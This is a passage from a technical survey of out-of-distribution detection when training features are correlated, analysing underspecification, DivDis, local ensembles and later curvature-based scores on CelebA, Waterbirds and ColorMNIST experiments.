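2. Predictors that use L, C or both therefore fit the training images equally well.
3. These predictors disagree about images in which L and C differ.
4. The prediction for such an image is therefore arbitrary, and a detector should flag it.

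Madras and colleagues call such a prediction underdetermined. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use a related term for whole training procedures. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, they call a procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on fresh data from the training distribution.

The first premise is true by construction when r = 1, apart from labelling errors. It is false when r = 0.9, because one training image in ten contradicts the rule that glasses mean "man", so a predictor that reads gender perfectly is more accurate than one that uses glasses. But gender may be harder to recognize. If a network recognizes glasses almost perfectly but gets gender right only 85% of the time, relying on glasses gives about 90% accuracy, and ignoring them lowers accuracy on ID images. D'Amour and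 colleagues call this a structural failure, because the predictor people want is not the most accurate one on the training distribution. With underspecification, the predictor people want is among the most accurate, but nothing in training selects it over the others.

The next two premises are easy to check for a predictor that receives only the two attributes. Training fixes its outputs for two of the four cells and leaves the other two free, so exactly four predictors fit the training data.

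| Rule for answering "man" | Man, glasses | Woman, no glasses | Man, no glasses | Woman, glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person is male | man | woman | man | woman |
| The person wears glasses | man | woman | woman | man |
| Both are true | man | woman | woman | woman |
| At least one is true | man | woman | man | man |

For each unseen cell, two rules give the answer "man" and two give "woman". Some pairs of rules give the same answer for a cell, as the rule that uses only gender and the rule that requires both attributes do for the woman with glasses.

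A real network receives pixels, and one attribute may be much easier to extract from them than the other. Equal fit then holds only for an ideal predictor that can extract both. A network can also use an unlabelled cue. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) trained networks on faces in which age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label perfectly. The networks labelled new faces of the same kind almost perfectly, but none of the three attributes was enough to account for this, which suggests that the networks were also using another cue.

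The step to "arbitrary" has a different problem, because taken literally it applies to every new image. For any photograph outside the training set, there is a function that follows the correct rule everywhere except on that photograph, where it gives the opposite answer. This function fits the training data perfectly and does practically as well as the correct rule on new ID images. If its existence made a prediction arbitrary, a detector would have to flag new photographs of men with glasses too. The argument therefore has to be limited to predictors that someone might want or that training might plausibly produce, which include both the one that uses gender and the one that uses glasses.

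### The label could mean either attribute

The training labels don't determine which of these two predictors the user wants. Scimeca and colleagues describe the general case with images $X_{ij}$, where $i$ is the colour of an object and $j$ its shape. The label is $i$ if the task is to name the colour and $j$ if it is to name the shape. A training set that contains only images with $i=j$ has the same labels for both tasks. Scimeca and colleagues call this a diagonal set, because its images lie on the diagonal of a table of colours and shapes.

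Every man with glasses in the face data has the label 1, and every woman without glasses has the label 0. The designer can choose to call this label "male" or "eyeglasses", and the network receives the same numbers either way. People know that the label means "male" because the designer told them or because they know how the designer made the dataset.

L ≠ C also selects the same test images whichever attribute is called L. A gender benchmark with glasses as the correlate and a glasses benchmark with gender as the correlate would therefore give the same network the same AUROC, but very different error rates. The classifier of Madras and colleagues got 98% of the L ≠ C images wrong as a gender classifier, so it would have got 98% of them right as an eyeglasses classifier. Under Averly and Chao's definition, the detector should reject nearly all of these images if the label is gender, but accept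 nearly all of them if the label is eyeglasses.

No predictor can avoid this by satisfying both readings. Scimeca and colleagues prove that a network fits the diagonal set if it classifies every image correctly by colour or if it classifies every image correctly by shape, but that no network can do both.

### A model with two weights

A linear model shows exactly what the training data leave open. Let $x_1$ be 1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and let $x_2$ be 1 with glasses and −1 without. The target is 1 for "man" and −1 for "woman", and the model predicts

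$$\hat y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$$

In training $x_1=x_2$, so the prediction is $(w_1+w_2)x_1$. It is correct for every training image if and only if $w_1+w_2=1$, so the training data determine only the sum of the weights. A man with glasses is the point $(1,1)$, and every model that fits the training data predicts 1 for him. A man without glasses is $(1,-1)$, and the prediction for him is $w_1-w_2$. This is 1 for the weights $(1,0)$, −1 for $(0,1)$ and 5 for $(3,-2)$, although all three models fit the training data perfectly.

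The model's final answer depends on how training begins. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. Because $x_1=x_2$, every step changes both weights by the same amount, so $w_1-w_2$ never changes. This difference is the prediction for the man without glasses, so training leaves that prediction unchanged. If both weights start at zero, they finish at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and the prediction for him is 0, exactly between the two classes. These are the smallest weights that fit. D'Amour and colleagues also use the fact that gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights in their analysis of a larger model.

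Madras and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on four datasets of numerical measurements. They added new features, each a weighted average of two existing ones, and trained a network on the expanded data. At test time they sometimes drew the new features independently, so that each value was ordinary by itself but no longer matched the two original features. Their detector estimates how much a prediction could change without making the model fit the training data worse. It found the mismatched examples better than nearest-neighbour distances did, and it still worked fairly well when they added noise to the new features.

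Even imperfectly correlated features can make a model's performance on a new population hard to predict. D'Amour and colleagues studied linear models that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so researchers commonly keep one from each group and drop the rest. They built 1,000 models that kept different variants. The models performed about equally well on new British participants from the same population as the training data, but their performance varied far more on participants whom the study classed as non-British. A model's performance on the British participants only weakly predicted its performance on the non-British participants (rank correlation 0.135).

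### Training still favours some cues

One objection is that the predictor a network learns isn't a random choice among those that fit. The linear model shows a version of this. Suppose glasses stand out more than gender, so that $x_2$ is 3 with glasses and −3 without. Gradient descent from zero then changes $w_2$ three times as much as $w_1$ and finishes at $(0.1, 0.3)$. The man without glasses is the point $(1,-3)$, and his prediction is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which is clearly "woman", even though gender fits the training data as well as glasses do.

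Scimeca and colleagues found the same tendency in real networks. They coloured the shapes in dSprites and set up a three-class task in which colour, size, shape and rotation each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on every combination of these attributes and counted how often the answer matched each one. Three very different kinds of network followed colour nearly all the time. Two of them matched the other attributes only a third of the time, as expected by chance. With the faces, the networks tended to follow ethnicity most, then gender, then age, though these preferences were weaker. The order mostly stayed the same across ten training runs from different starting weights.

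Their explanation is that networks tend to learn the simplest cue that works. They measured simplicity by the size of the smallest network that could learn each attribute. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600, shape 17,600 and rotation more than 273,000. The networks relied on the attributes in the same order, with colour used most and rotation least. Simple functions also correspond to a larger share of a network's possible parameter settings, so training is more likely to end at one of them.

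If "arbitrary" means that the answer changes from one training run to the next, these results count against the argument. A network that could use either gender or glasses might use glasses in every run. In other settings, D'Amour and colleagues found that networks could learn different shortcuts when only the random seed changed. How much the answer varies probably depends on how much simpler one cue is than the other, and a detector can't rely on disagreement between training runs.

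The symmetry of the labels allows a better version of the argument. One user wants a gender classifier, another wants an eyeglasses classifier, and both supply the same training set. If they use the same training procedure, they get the same network, which gives both users the same answer for the woman with glasses. Her gender and her glasses call for different labels, so the answer is wrong for one of the users. The preference for simple cues may make the answer predictable, but that preference doesn't depend on which classifier the user wants. This version also avoids the problem of applying to every new image, because a man with glasses gets the same label whether the labels mean gender or eyeglasses.

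So training a gender classifier only on these photographs gives it no evidence about how to classify a woman with glasses, however consistent its answer is. That is a good reason to flag her photograph if someone is going to act on the answer, but not to flag it for the archivist, who doesn't use the answer.

### Learning several predictors, then asking for labels

A user who wants a correct answer, not just a warning, has to supply the missing information. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) propose DivDis, a method that learns several predictors and then uses a few labels to choose among them. In their example, the training images show cows on grass and camels on sand, so one predictor could classify images by the animal and another by the background. The label of a single image of a cow in the desert would show which predictor is right.

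DivDis uses one network with two or more final layers, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction. All the heads learn to label the training images correctly. They also learn from a second set of images, which has no labels but does contain the unseen combinations. On this set, training pushes the predictions of the heads towards statistical independence, by reducing their mutual information:

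$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)\,\|\,p(\hat y_1)\,p(\hat y_2)\bigr)$$

This quantity is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. Rewarding disagreement instead would work less well, because a head could use the same cue as the other head and always give the opposite answer.

The four rules for the faces show why independence is a good target. If the unlabelled set has equal numbers of images from all four cells, the gender rule and the glasses rule agree on exactly half the images, and their outputs are independent. No other pair of the four rules has this property. For example, whenever the rule that requires both attributes outputs "man", the gender rule does too. With two heads, the method should therefore tend to find the gender rule and the glasses rule.

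The user then labels the images on which the heads disagree most, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most of them right. Lee, Yao and Finn usually asked for 16 labels. They tested the method on versions of Waterbirds and CelebA with all the rare cells removed from the labelled training set, and measured each classifier's accuracy on its worst cell.

| Label and correlate | Ordinary training, worst cell | DivDis, worst cell |
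|---|---|---|
| Bird type and background | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open and lipstick | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| Attractive and smiling | 41.1% | 68.5% |

Training two networks in the ordinary way didn't achieve this. On the bird images, the pair reached 34.8% on the worst cell, and using the extra labels to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0%. This fits the finding that networks tend to learn the same cue, because the labels can't help pick out a network that uses the bird if neither one does.

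The method needs unlabelled images of the unseen combinations during training. For the faces, these would be photographs of women with glasses and men without them. An OOD detector is often meant for cases where nobody has thought to collect such images. If the user has them and keeps the head that uses gender, the labelled training set still contains no women with glasses, but the classifier should now usually classify them correctly. By the rule of Averly and Chao, the detector should then accept them.

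## The gender and eyeglasses experiment

Madras and colleagues' detection score, local ensembles, uses only a trained classifier and its training data, whereas DivDis needs unlabelled images. They posted the paper in 2019 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. In 2021 they retitled it *Detecting Underspecification with Local Ensembles*.

### A first test on tables of numbers

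The four tables of measurements on which they first tried the score cover house prices, diabetes, abalone (a shellfish) and wine. Each added column mixes two existing ones, $x_i$ and $x_j$, with a random weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde x=\beta x_i+(1-\beta)x_j$$

In the OOD test rows, $\tilde x$ no longer matches the two columns it came from.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.3 and a model uses a weighted sum of the columns. Raising the weight on $x_i$ by 0.3 and on $x_j$ by 0.7, and lowering the weight on $\tilde x$ by 1, changes the sum by $0.3x_i+0.7x_j-\tilde x$, which is zero for every training row but usually not for an OOD row. The first layer of the researchers' networks computed 20 such sums, so each added column gave a network 20 separate ways to change without altering any training prediction.

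Each test used 1,000 in-distribution rows and 1,000 out-of-distribution rows. On the wine data, local ensembles outperformed nearest-neighbour distances on average over five training runs, no matter how many columns the researchers added. The other three tables gave similar results.

### Directions in which the training loss is flat

The score applies the same reasoning to all of a network's adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$. Training lowers a loss $\mathcal L(\theta)$, which measures how badly the network fits the training data. Suppose it stops at a minimum, $\theta^\star$. A small change $\Delta$ then raises the loss by about

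$$\mathcal L(\theta^\star+\Delta)-\mathcal L(\theta^\star)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors $\xi_1,\xi_2,\dots$ are perpendicular directions in the space of parameters, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the curvature of the loss along $\xi_j$. A step of length $t$ along $\xi_j$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda_jt^2$. If $\lambda_j$ is close to zero, the direction is flat, and the network can move along it and fit the training data as well as before. The networks within reach of such steps make up the local ensemble.

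The prediction $\hat y(x)$ for a new image may still change. To a first approximation it changes by $g(x)^{\top}\Delta$, where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the parameters. Madras and colleagues order the eigenvectors by the size of their eigenvalues, treat the first $m$ as steep, and make the rest the columns of a matrix $U_m$. The score is the length of the part of the gradient that lies in the flat directions:

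$$\mathcal E_m(x)=\lVert U_m^{\top}g(x)\rVert$$

They prove a proposition that links this length to the spread of predictions. Take a random change to the parameters with mean zero and covariance $\epsilon I$, and keep only its flat part, $\Delta$. The covariance of $\Delta$ is then $\epsilon\,U_mU_m^{\top}$, so the variance of the change in the prediction is

$$\operatorname{Var}\bigl(g(x)^{\top}\Delta\bigr)=\epsilon\,g(x)^{\top}U_mU_m^{\top}g(x)=\epsilon\,\mathcal E_m(x)^2$$

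The score is therefore proportional to the standard deviation of the local ensemble's predictions. This proportionality is exact under the linear approximation, and for a real network it is only as accurate as that approximation.

The researchers also trained 20 networks on each of the four tables, from different random starting points, to compare the score with the spread of real ensembles. The correlation between a row's average score and the standard deviation of its 20 predictions was 0.87 for wine, 0.76 for both house prices and abalone, and 0.50 for diabetes.

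### The score for the model with two weights

The linear model of gender and glasses shows what the score should do. Its prediction is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and $x_1=x_2$ in every training image. If the loss is half the average squared error, the Hessian is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

It has eigenvalue 2 along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and eigenvalue 0 along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights is simply the input $(x_1,x_2)$, so the score is

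$$\mathcal E_1(x)=\frac{|x_1-x_2|}{\sqrt2}$$

A man with glasses, at $(1,1)$, gets 0. A man without glasses, at $(1,-1)$, gets $\sqrt2$, as does a woman with glasses.

The weights don't appear in this formula, so the score is the same whichever solution training reaches. It also stays high when training predictably favours one cue. When glasses count three times as much, gradient descent from zero always gives the man without glasses a prediction of −0.8, or "woman". The flat direction is then $(3,-1)/\sqrt{10}$. The man without glasses, at $(1,-3)$, scores about 1.90, while a man with glasses still scores 0. Comparing several training runs from zero would show no disagreement.

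When gender and glasses are only partially correlated, the result depends on the chosen cut-off. With balanced attributes and r = 0.9, the correlation is 0.8 and the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2. The variance along the direction that separates gender from glasses is then 0.2 instead of zero, and the cut-off determines whether that is small enough to treat as zero.

The model makes the task look easier than it is, because gender and glasses are both inputs and changing one weight is enough to use either. A network has to work out both from pixels. If it has learned features for glasses but not for gender, there may be no gender classifier nearby in parameter space. Madras and colleagues say their method can't fully replace an ensemble of separately trained networks, which can include solutions from quite different regions of that space.

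### Computing the score for a network

For the faces, Madras and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, followed by a layer of 30 units. The network has 1.37 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 1.9 trillion entries. They used the Lanczos iteration, which approximates the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian. Software can compute these products without writing out the matrix. They ran 3,000 iterations, estimated each product from only 80 training images, and removed from each gradient its components along the 3,000 approximate eigenvectors.

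The remaining 99.8% of the directions make up the "flat" part, though many of them may not be very flat. The researchers chose the cut-off partly to limit memory use, and say that more eigenvectors would sometimes have helped. Storing 3,000 vectors of 1.37 million numbers takes about 16 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

They also tested a variant that uses the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the prediction. The loss for an image depends on its label, which a detector doesn't have, so they computed the score for each possible label and kept the smallest.

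This ties the loss variant to the classifier's confidence. Suppose the prediction is a single logit, and $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to "man". The derivative of the usual classification loss with respect to the logit is $p-1$ if the label is "man" and $p$ if it is "woman". Taking the smaller of the two in size gives

$$\mathcal E_{\text{loss}}(x)=\min(p,1-p)\;\mathcal E_m(x)$$

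The first factor is the MaxProb score, one minus the highest probability. It is 0.5 for an undecided classifier and 0.02 for one that is 98% confident, so a confident mistake can get a low overall score even if the flat directions leave its prediction undetermined. Madras and colleagues suggest that this similarity to MaxProb explains why the two scores gave similar results.

### Results for four pairs of attributes

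The researchers paired each of Male and Attractive with eyeglasses and with hats, and trained one network for each of the four resulting tasks. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing the 500 test images with L ≠ C from the 500 with L = C.

| Score | Male, Eyeglasses | Male, Wearing Hat | Attractive, Eyeglasses | Attractive, Wearing Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 0.738 | 0.677 | 0.461 | 0.433 |
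| Nearest neighbour, pixels | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.521 | 0.547 |
| Nearest neighbour, all activations | 0.584 | 0.578 | 0.503 | 0.533 |
| Nearest neighbour, final hidden layer | 0.589 | 0.517 | 0.480 | 0.497 |
| Local ensembles, loss | 0.770 | 0.684 | 0.454 | 0.456 |
| Local ensembles, prediction | 0.364 | 0.544 | 0.519 | 0.582 |

The loss variant has the best score, 0.770, on gender and eyeglasses. MaxProb, which needs no Hessian, scores within 0.032 of the loss variant on that pair and within 0.007 on gender and hats. With Attractive as the label, no score exceeds 0.521 for eyeglasses or 0.582 for hats.

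The classifiers themselves failed on all four tasks.

| Label and correlate | Error when L = C | Error when L ≠ C |
|---|---|---|
| Male, Eyeglasses | 3% | 98% |
| Male, Wearing Hat | 6% | 96% |
| Attractive, Eyeglasses | 1% | 90% |
| Attractive, Wearing Hat | 2% | 93% |

The detectors did worst where a warning would have been very useful. The error of the network for Attractive and Eyeglasses rose from 1% to 90%, and no score separated the two sets of images much better than chance.

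### What the networks had learned

The gender classifier had learned eyeglasses. It was right about them in 97% of the L = C images and 98% of the others.

The shortage of men in the training data may account for part of the 98% error. If the researchers drew the test images in the proportions found in CelebA, a classifier that always answered "woman" would have been wrong on about 8% of the L = C images and 96% of the L ≠ C images. The network was wrong on only 3% of the L = C images, so it must have recognized more than half of the men with glasses.

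The same proportions affect how to interpret MaxProb's AUROC of 0.738. In 88% of the pairs used to compute it, the in-distribution image is a woman without glasses and the OOD image is a man without glasses. The network classifies nearly all of these people as women, but it must tend to be less confident about the men for the AUROC to be this high. It had probably learned to detect gender, or something correlated with gender such as hair length, but too weakly to change its answer. The result might have been quite different with balanced cells.

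With Attractive as the label, MaxProb falls below 0.5 for both correlates, so the networks tended to be more confident about the images they mostly got wrong. This may be because faces labelled attractive appear in clearer, more frontal photographs, where it would be easier to see that there are no glasses or hat. Madras and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Scores below chance and the choice of variant

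The prediction variant has an AUROC of 0.364 for gender and eyeglasses. Reversing the sign of its score would raise this to 0.636, but would also lower its AUROC for Attractive and Wearing Hat from 0.582 to 0.418. Anyone with enough labelled OOD images to choose the right sign could instead use them to improve the classifier.

Choosing between the variants raises the same problem, because a user has to pick one in advance. Madras and colleagues report that local ensembles beat the other scores by a statistically significant margin on two tasks, with the loss variant on the Male and Eyeglasses task and with the prediction variant on the Attractive and Wearing Hat task. Over the four tasks, the loss variant averages 0.591, MaxProb 0.577 and the prediction variant 0.502.

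### Sampling error and retraining

With 500 images in each set, an AUROC of 0.77 has a standard error of about 0.015 from the choice of test images alone, which gives a 95% interval from 0.74 to 0.80. At an AUROC of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.018, so results between 0.464 and 0.536 are compatible with chance. Of the twelve results for Attractive, six fall in this range, four fall below it and two fall above it. The scores of 0.770 and 0.738 come from the same test images, so part of the sampling error cancels when they are compared, and a difference of 0.032 can therefore be significant.

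These intervals describe one trained network. If the researchers had retrained the gender classifier from a different starting point, it might have relied on glasses a little more or less, and ranking the images by its confidence might have given a different order. With only one network per task, the experiment can't show how much the AUROCs would vary across training runs.

This also limits the explanation that Madras and colleagues offer for the differences between tasks. They estimated the largest eigenvalues of all four networks. The networks for Attractive, where the loss variant failed, had larger eigenvalues. In the two networks for which local ensembles beat the other scores, the largest negative eigenvalue was smaller relative to the largest positive one, and using more eigenvectors improved the result. A negative eigenvalue means that a step along its eigenvector would lower the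 loss further, so the network has not reached a minimum and the derivation of the score doesn't strictly apply.

The second pattern makes sense, and the training procedure makes it more plausible. The researchers stopped training after 100 steps without improvement, and each step used 32 images, so a network could stop after only 3,200 images without improving. But they offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and four networks are too few to test it. Two networks chosen at random from the four would be the two successful ones one time in six. A proper test would be to train twenty networks per task and check whether those closer to a minimum gave better scores.

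### Later versions of the score

Two later methods addressed the negative eigenvalues and the memory use. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) replaced the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change in the parameters alters the network's predicted probabilities on the training images. The Fisher matrix never has negative eigenvalues, even if training stopped early.

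Their method, SCOD, also replaces the sharp cut-off between steep and flat directions with a gradual one. Local ensembles multiply the squared gradient in each direction by 0 or 1, whereas SCOD multiplies it by $c/(\lambda_j+c)$, where $\lambda_j$ is the direction's eigenvalue and $c$ is a constant. With $c=0.2$, a direction with eigenvalue 0.2 gets a weight of 0.5 and one with eigenvalue 1.8 gets a weight of 0.1. This gradual weighting would suit a correlation of r = 0.9 better than a sharp cut-off.

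However, SCOD measures the change in the predicted probabilities, not in the logit. For a two-class classifier, this introduces a factor of $p(1-p)$, which is about 13 times smaller at 98% confidence than at 50%. If the classifier confidently labels a man without glasses as a woman, this factor would lower his score, much as in the loss variant of local ensembles.

Sharma and colleagues found that local ensembles, which they used as a baseline, did worse than SCOD on many tasks, especially with large networks and datasets. They suspect this is because small random batches of training images give a poor estimate of the Hessian. Their main tests include white wines for a network trained on red ones, rotated digits, and aircraft camera images taken at other times of day and in other weather. On CIFAR-10, SCOD did worse than a simple score based on the classifier's own uncertainty until they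 restricted SCOD to the last layers of the network. These tests change the inputs in many ways at once and don't show whether SCOD would detect a broken correlation.

Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, reduced the memory needed to compute the local-ensemble score. They use a matrix closely related to the Fisher matrix and compress each eigenvector with a random transformation that roughly preserves lengths. The Lanczos method normally has to store every full-length vector to keep the vectors perpendicular to one another. Miani, Beretta and Hauberg proved that compressing the vectors first and making them perpendicular afterwards adds only a small error. For a CelebA network with 3.9 million parameters, they compressed each vector to 10,000 numbers, which let them use 100 directions under a memory limit that allowed ordinary local ensembles only three.

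These experiments also produced scores far below chance, on tests that look much easier than the one with faces. When Miani and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing, local ensembles had an AUROC of 0.27 and the compressed version 0.26. An ensemble of five separately trained networks, which takes more compute, reached 0.94. When the training and OOD datasets were swapped, local ensembles reached 0.80. The published results leave out two of the ten ImageNet classes used as OOD data, and some types of image corruption, because no method reached 0.5 on them, so the reported averages somewhat overstate how well the methods perform.

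Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of the loss directly on ID and OOD images in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the largest eigenvalue was about 203 on ID images, 1,228 on similar-looking OOD images and 3,417 on very different ones. Madras and colleagues instead compute the Hessian from the training data alone and bring in the test image through its gradient.

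Park and colleagues turned their finding into a cheap score, FOLD, that measures curvature with respect to the feature vector instead of all the parameters. It averaged an AUROC of 0.872 on standard CIFAR and ImageNet benchmarks, against 0.844 for maximum softmax probability. With only two classes, though, and without a step that rescales the feature vector, the formula reduces to

$$s_{\text{FOLD}}(x)=p(1-p)\,\lVert w_1-w_2\rVert^2$$

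where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the final-layer weights of the two classes. The last factor is the same for every image, so this version ranks images exactly as MaxProb does. On the gender and eyeglasses test it would get the same 0.738, and only the rescaling could make the full method do better or worse.

*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis et al., 2026) studies ensembles whose members share all of a network except the final layer. The members tend to converge on the same function, so they stop disagreeing even about OOD images. A penalty on correlations between the members' internal outputs raised the variance of their predictions on ID images from 0.00005 to 0.0093, compared with 0.0221 for separately trained networks. The penalty can't help if the shared features have already lost the relevant information. For example, if men and women without glasses had identical feature vectors, each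 final layer would give the same answer for both. Local ensembles can change the earlier layers too, at least by small amounts.

### Holding out a whole attribute

Later papers also tested detectors of this kind on CelebA, but with a different design. Miani and colleagues removed every face with eyeglasses, a moustache or a beard from the training data and used those faces as the OOD images. They trained the network to predict many attributes at once. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the held-out groups, for two memory limits given as multiples of the network's size.

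| Score | Memory for 3 copies of the network | Memory for 10 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed local ensembles | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| SCOD | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Local ensembles, related matrix | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Local ensembles, Hessian | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Separately trained networks | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Most of these figures come from three trained networks and have standard deviations of 0.02 or 0.03. The gap between the loss variant and MaxProb in the gender and eyeglasses experiment is about the same size, although the two tests may not vary by the same amount.

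*Improving Compositionality of Neural Networks by Decoding Representations to Inputs* (Wu, Goodman and Ermon, 2021) had already held out faces with hats, blond hair or bald heads, one group at a time. An ensemble of separately trained networks scored 0.526, 0.509 and 0.503 on the three groups. Two other ways of getting varied predictions, randomly switching off parts of a network and drawing its parameters at random, scored at most 0.519. The paper's own method trains a second network to turn the classifier's internal activations back into images, then classifies those images and measures how much the answers disagree. It scored 0.604, 0.593 and 0.615.

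The near-chance results may be partly due to how Wu and colleagues measured disagreement. They counted only the class each network predicted, not its confidence. If all the networks predict the same class for most images, most of the scores are tied at zero and the AUROC stays close to 0.5, even if the networks' confidence is much lower on the held-out faces.

Holding out every face with glasses tests whether a detector recognizes a new attribute value, not an unseen combination of attributes. Suppose a detector scores every face with glasses 1 and every other face 0. Its AUROC would be 1 when all faces with glasses are held out, but on the correlated test it would be 0.5 with balanced cells and about 0.48 with cells in CelebA's own proportions. The 0.72 for compressed local ensembles therefore can't be compared with the 0.770 of Madras and colleagues to measure progress.

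## Detecting a new class that shares a familiar attribute

Ming and colleagues used partial correlations in training and tested detectors on images that belong to neither training class. An empty lake, for example, is neither a waterbird nor a landbird, but most waterbirds in the training set had water behind them. They examined whether the familiar water makes the lake harder to detect.

Their model of an image $x$ splits its latent factors into two groups:

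$$x=\tau(z_{\text{inv}},z_e)$$

The invariant features $z_{\text{inv}}$ identify the class, the environmental features $z_e$ occur with the class but don't define it, and $\tau$ turns both into pixels. Ming and colleagues call an image OOD only if its class is new, and they sort OOD images by whether the environmental features are also new.

| | Familiar background | New background |
|---|---|---|
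| **Training class** | Waterbird on water or land: ID | Waterbird in a kitchen: the classifier should still get it right |
| **New class** | Boat on water: shared-nuisance OOD | Cat indoors: unrelated OOD |

They call the two kinds in the bottom row spurious and non-spurious OOD. Under this rule, the woman with glasses isn't OOD, because her class isn't new.

### Three tasks

In the first task, the classifier separates waterbirds from landbirds pasted onto water or land, and the shared-nuisance images are landscapes without a bird. In the second task, the classifier separates grey hair from other hair in CelebA. Ming and colleagues trained on 6,136 men and 1,262 women with grey hair, and 1,262 men and 6,136 women without it, so the more common gender made up 82.9% of each class, which they report as r ≈ 0.8. The shared-nuisance images show bald men, who have the familiar gender but no hair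 colour to classify. In the third task, ColorMNIST, the classifier learns the digits 0 and 1 on coloured backgrounds and then receives other digits on the same colours.

For comparison, the researchers used unrelated images of house numbers and two collections of scene photographs, LSUN and iSUN. In the digit task, they used textures instead of house numbers. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, four times at each setting. The table gives the FPR95 of the energy score, with the standard deviation over the four runs for the shared-nuisance images. A detector that scored images at random would accept 95% of them.

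| Task | r | Shared-nuisance images accepted | Unrelated images accepted, average of three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.5 | 59.89% ± 12.40 | 19.20% |
| Waterbirds | 0.7 | 74.22% ± 13.12 | 37.35% |
| Waterbirds | 0.9 | 74.39% ± 12.50 | 51.32% |
| CelebA | 0.7 | 70.18% ± 1.76 | 12.05% |
| CelebA | 0.8 | 71.28% ± 4.12 | 13.94% |
| ColorMNIST | 0.25 | 5.40% ± 1.81 | 0.17% |
| ColorMNIST | 0.35 | 13.5% ± 1.90 | 0.44% |
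| ColorMNIST | 0.45 | 30.45% ± 10.42 | 7.65% |

Ming and colleagues conclude that shared-nuisance images are much harder to detect than unrelated ones, and that a stronger correlation makes both kinds harder to detect. The first pattern appears in every row, but the evidence for the second is weaker.

On Waterbirds, the FPR95 for landscapes rises by 14.5 points between r = 0.5 and r = 0.9. With four runs at each setting and standard deviations of about 12 points, the standard error of that difference is about 8.8 points. The 95% interval is roughly −7 to 36, so the results are consistent with a large effect or no effect. The whole rise occurs between r = 0.5 and r = 0.7, after which the average changes by only 0.17 points. The AUROC falls from 0.885 to 0.810 and then to 0.798, which also suggests worse detection but is uncertain too.

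ColorMNIST gives the clearest evidence. The FPR95 for new digits more than doubled between the first two settings, while the runs varied by only about 2 points. Scene photographs also became harder to detect on Waterbirds. Between r = 0.5 and r = 0.9, the share accepted as in-distribution rose from 19.7% to 57.4% for iSUN and from 22.6% to 52.7% for LSUN. CelebA adds little, because its two settings are close together and the results differed by 1.1 points.

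### Five detection scores

The researchers also compared energy with four other scores. ODIN is a version of maximum softmax probability (MSP) that rescales the logits and slightly changes the image before scoring it. The Gram score, which is feature-based like the Mahalanobis distance, checks whether products of pairs of internal features fall within the range found in training. The table gives the FPR95 for Waterbirds at r = 0.7 and CelebA at r ≈ 0.8.

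| Score | Empty landscapes | Unrelated, Waterbirds | Bald men | Unrelated, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.68% | 47.53% | 83.70% | 22.60% |
| ODIN | 77.25% | 34.06% | 81.07% | 11.49% |
| Energy | 74.22% | 37.35% | 71.28% | 13.94% |
| Mahalanobis | 69.35% | 0.80% | 78.75% | 2.33% |
| Gram | 58.25% | 0.65% | 81.21% | 3.11% |

Replacing MSP with the Mahalanobis distance almost eliminates the misses on unrelated images, but the detector still accepts 69.35% of the landscapes. Testing only on house numbers and scenes would not reveal this failure. On images of bald men, the feature-based scores have no clear advantage. Energy has the lowest FPR95, while Mahalanobis has a slightly higher AUROC, 0.831 against 0.820.

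The feature-based scores detected new digits on familiar colours better than MSP did. At r = 0.45, MSP accepted 43.0% of these images as in-distribution, compared with 15.0% for Mahalanobis and 4.3% for Gram. Some detectors can therefore detect a new class even when it shares a familiar attribute.

The Mahalanobis detector also had an advantage because Ming and colleagues combined features from all the network's layers. Zhang and Ranganath point out that this requires some OOD images for validation.

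### Does the shared attribute cause the misses?

Ming and colleagues blame the classifier's reliance on environmental features, and cite its predictions as evidence. It classified 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds, 80.7% of the empty land scenes as landbirds, and 86.5% of the bald men as grey-haired. They also prove that a classifier can assign arbitrarily high confidence to an image with no features relevant to the classes.

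The labels are only indirect evidence, because detection depends on the score. A classifier with only two bird classes might label a lake a waterbird with a probability of only 0.55, and MSP would probably flag the image. The labels also don't show that the background determines the prediction when a bird is present. At r = 0.7, a classifier that used only the background would correctly label 70% of images like those in the training set. The paper's classifier had an accuracy of 96.6%, so it must have recognized most of the birds. It may rely on the background only when the image contains no bird.

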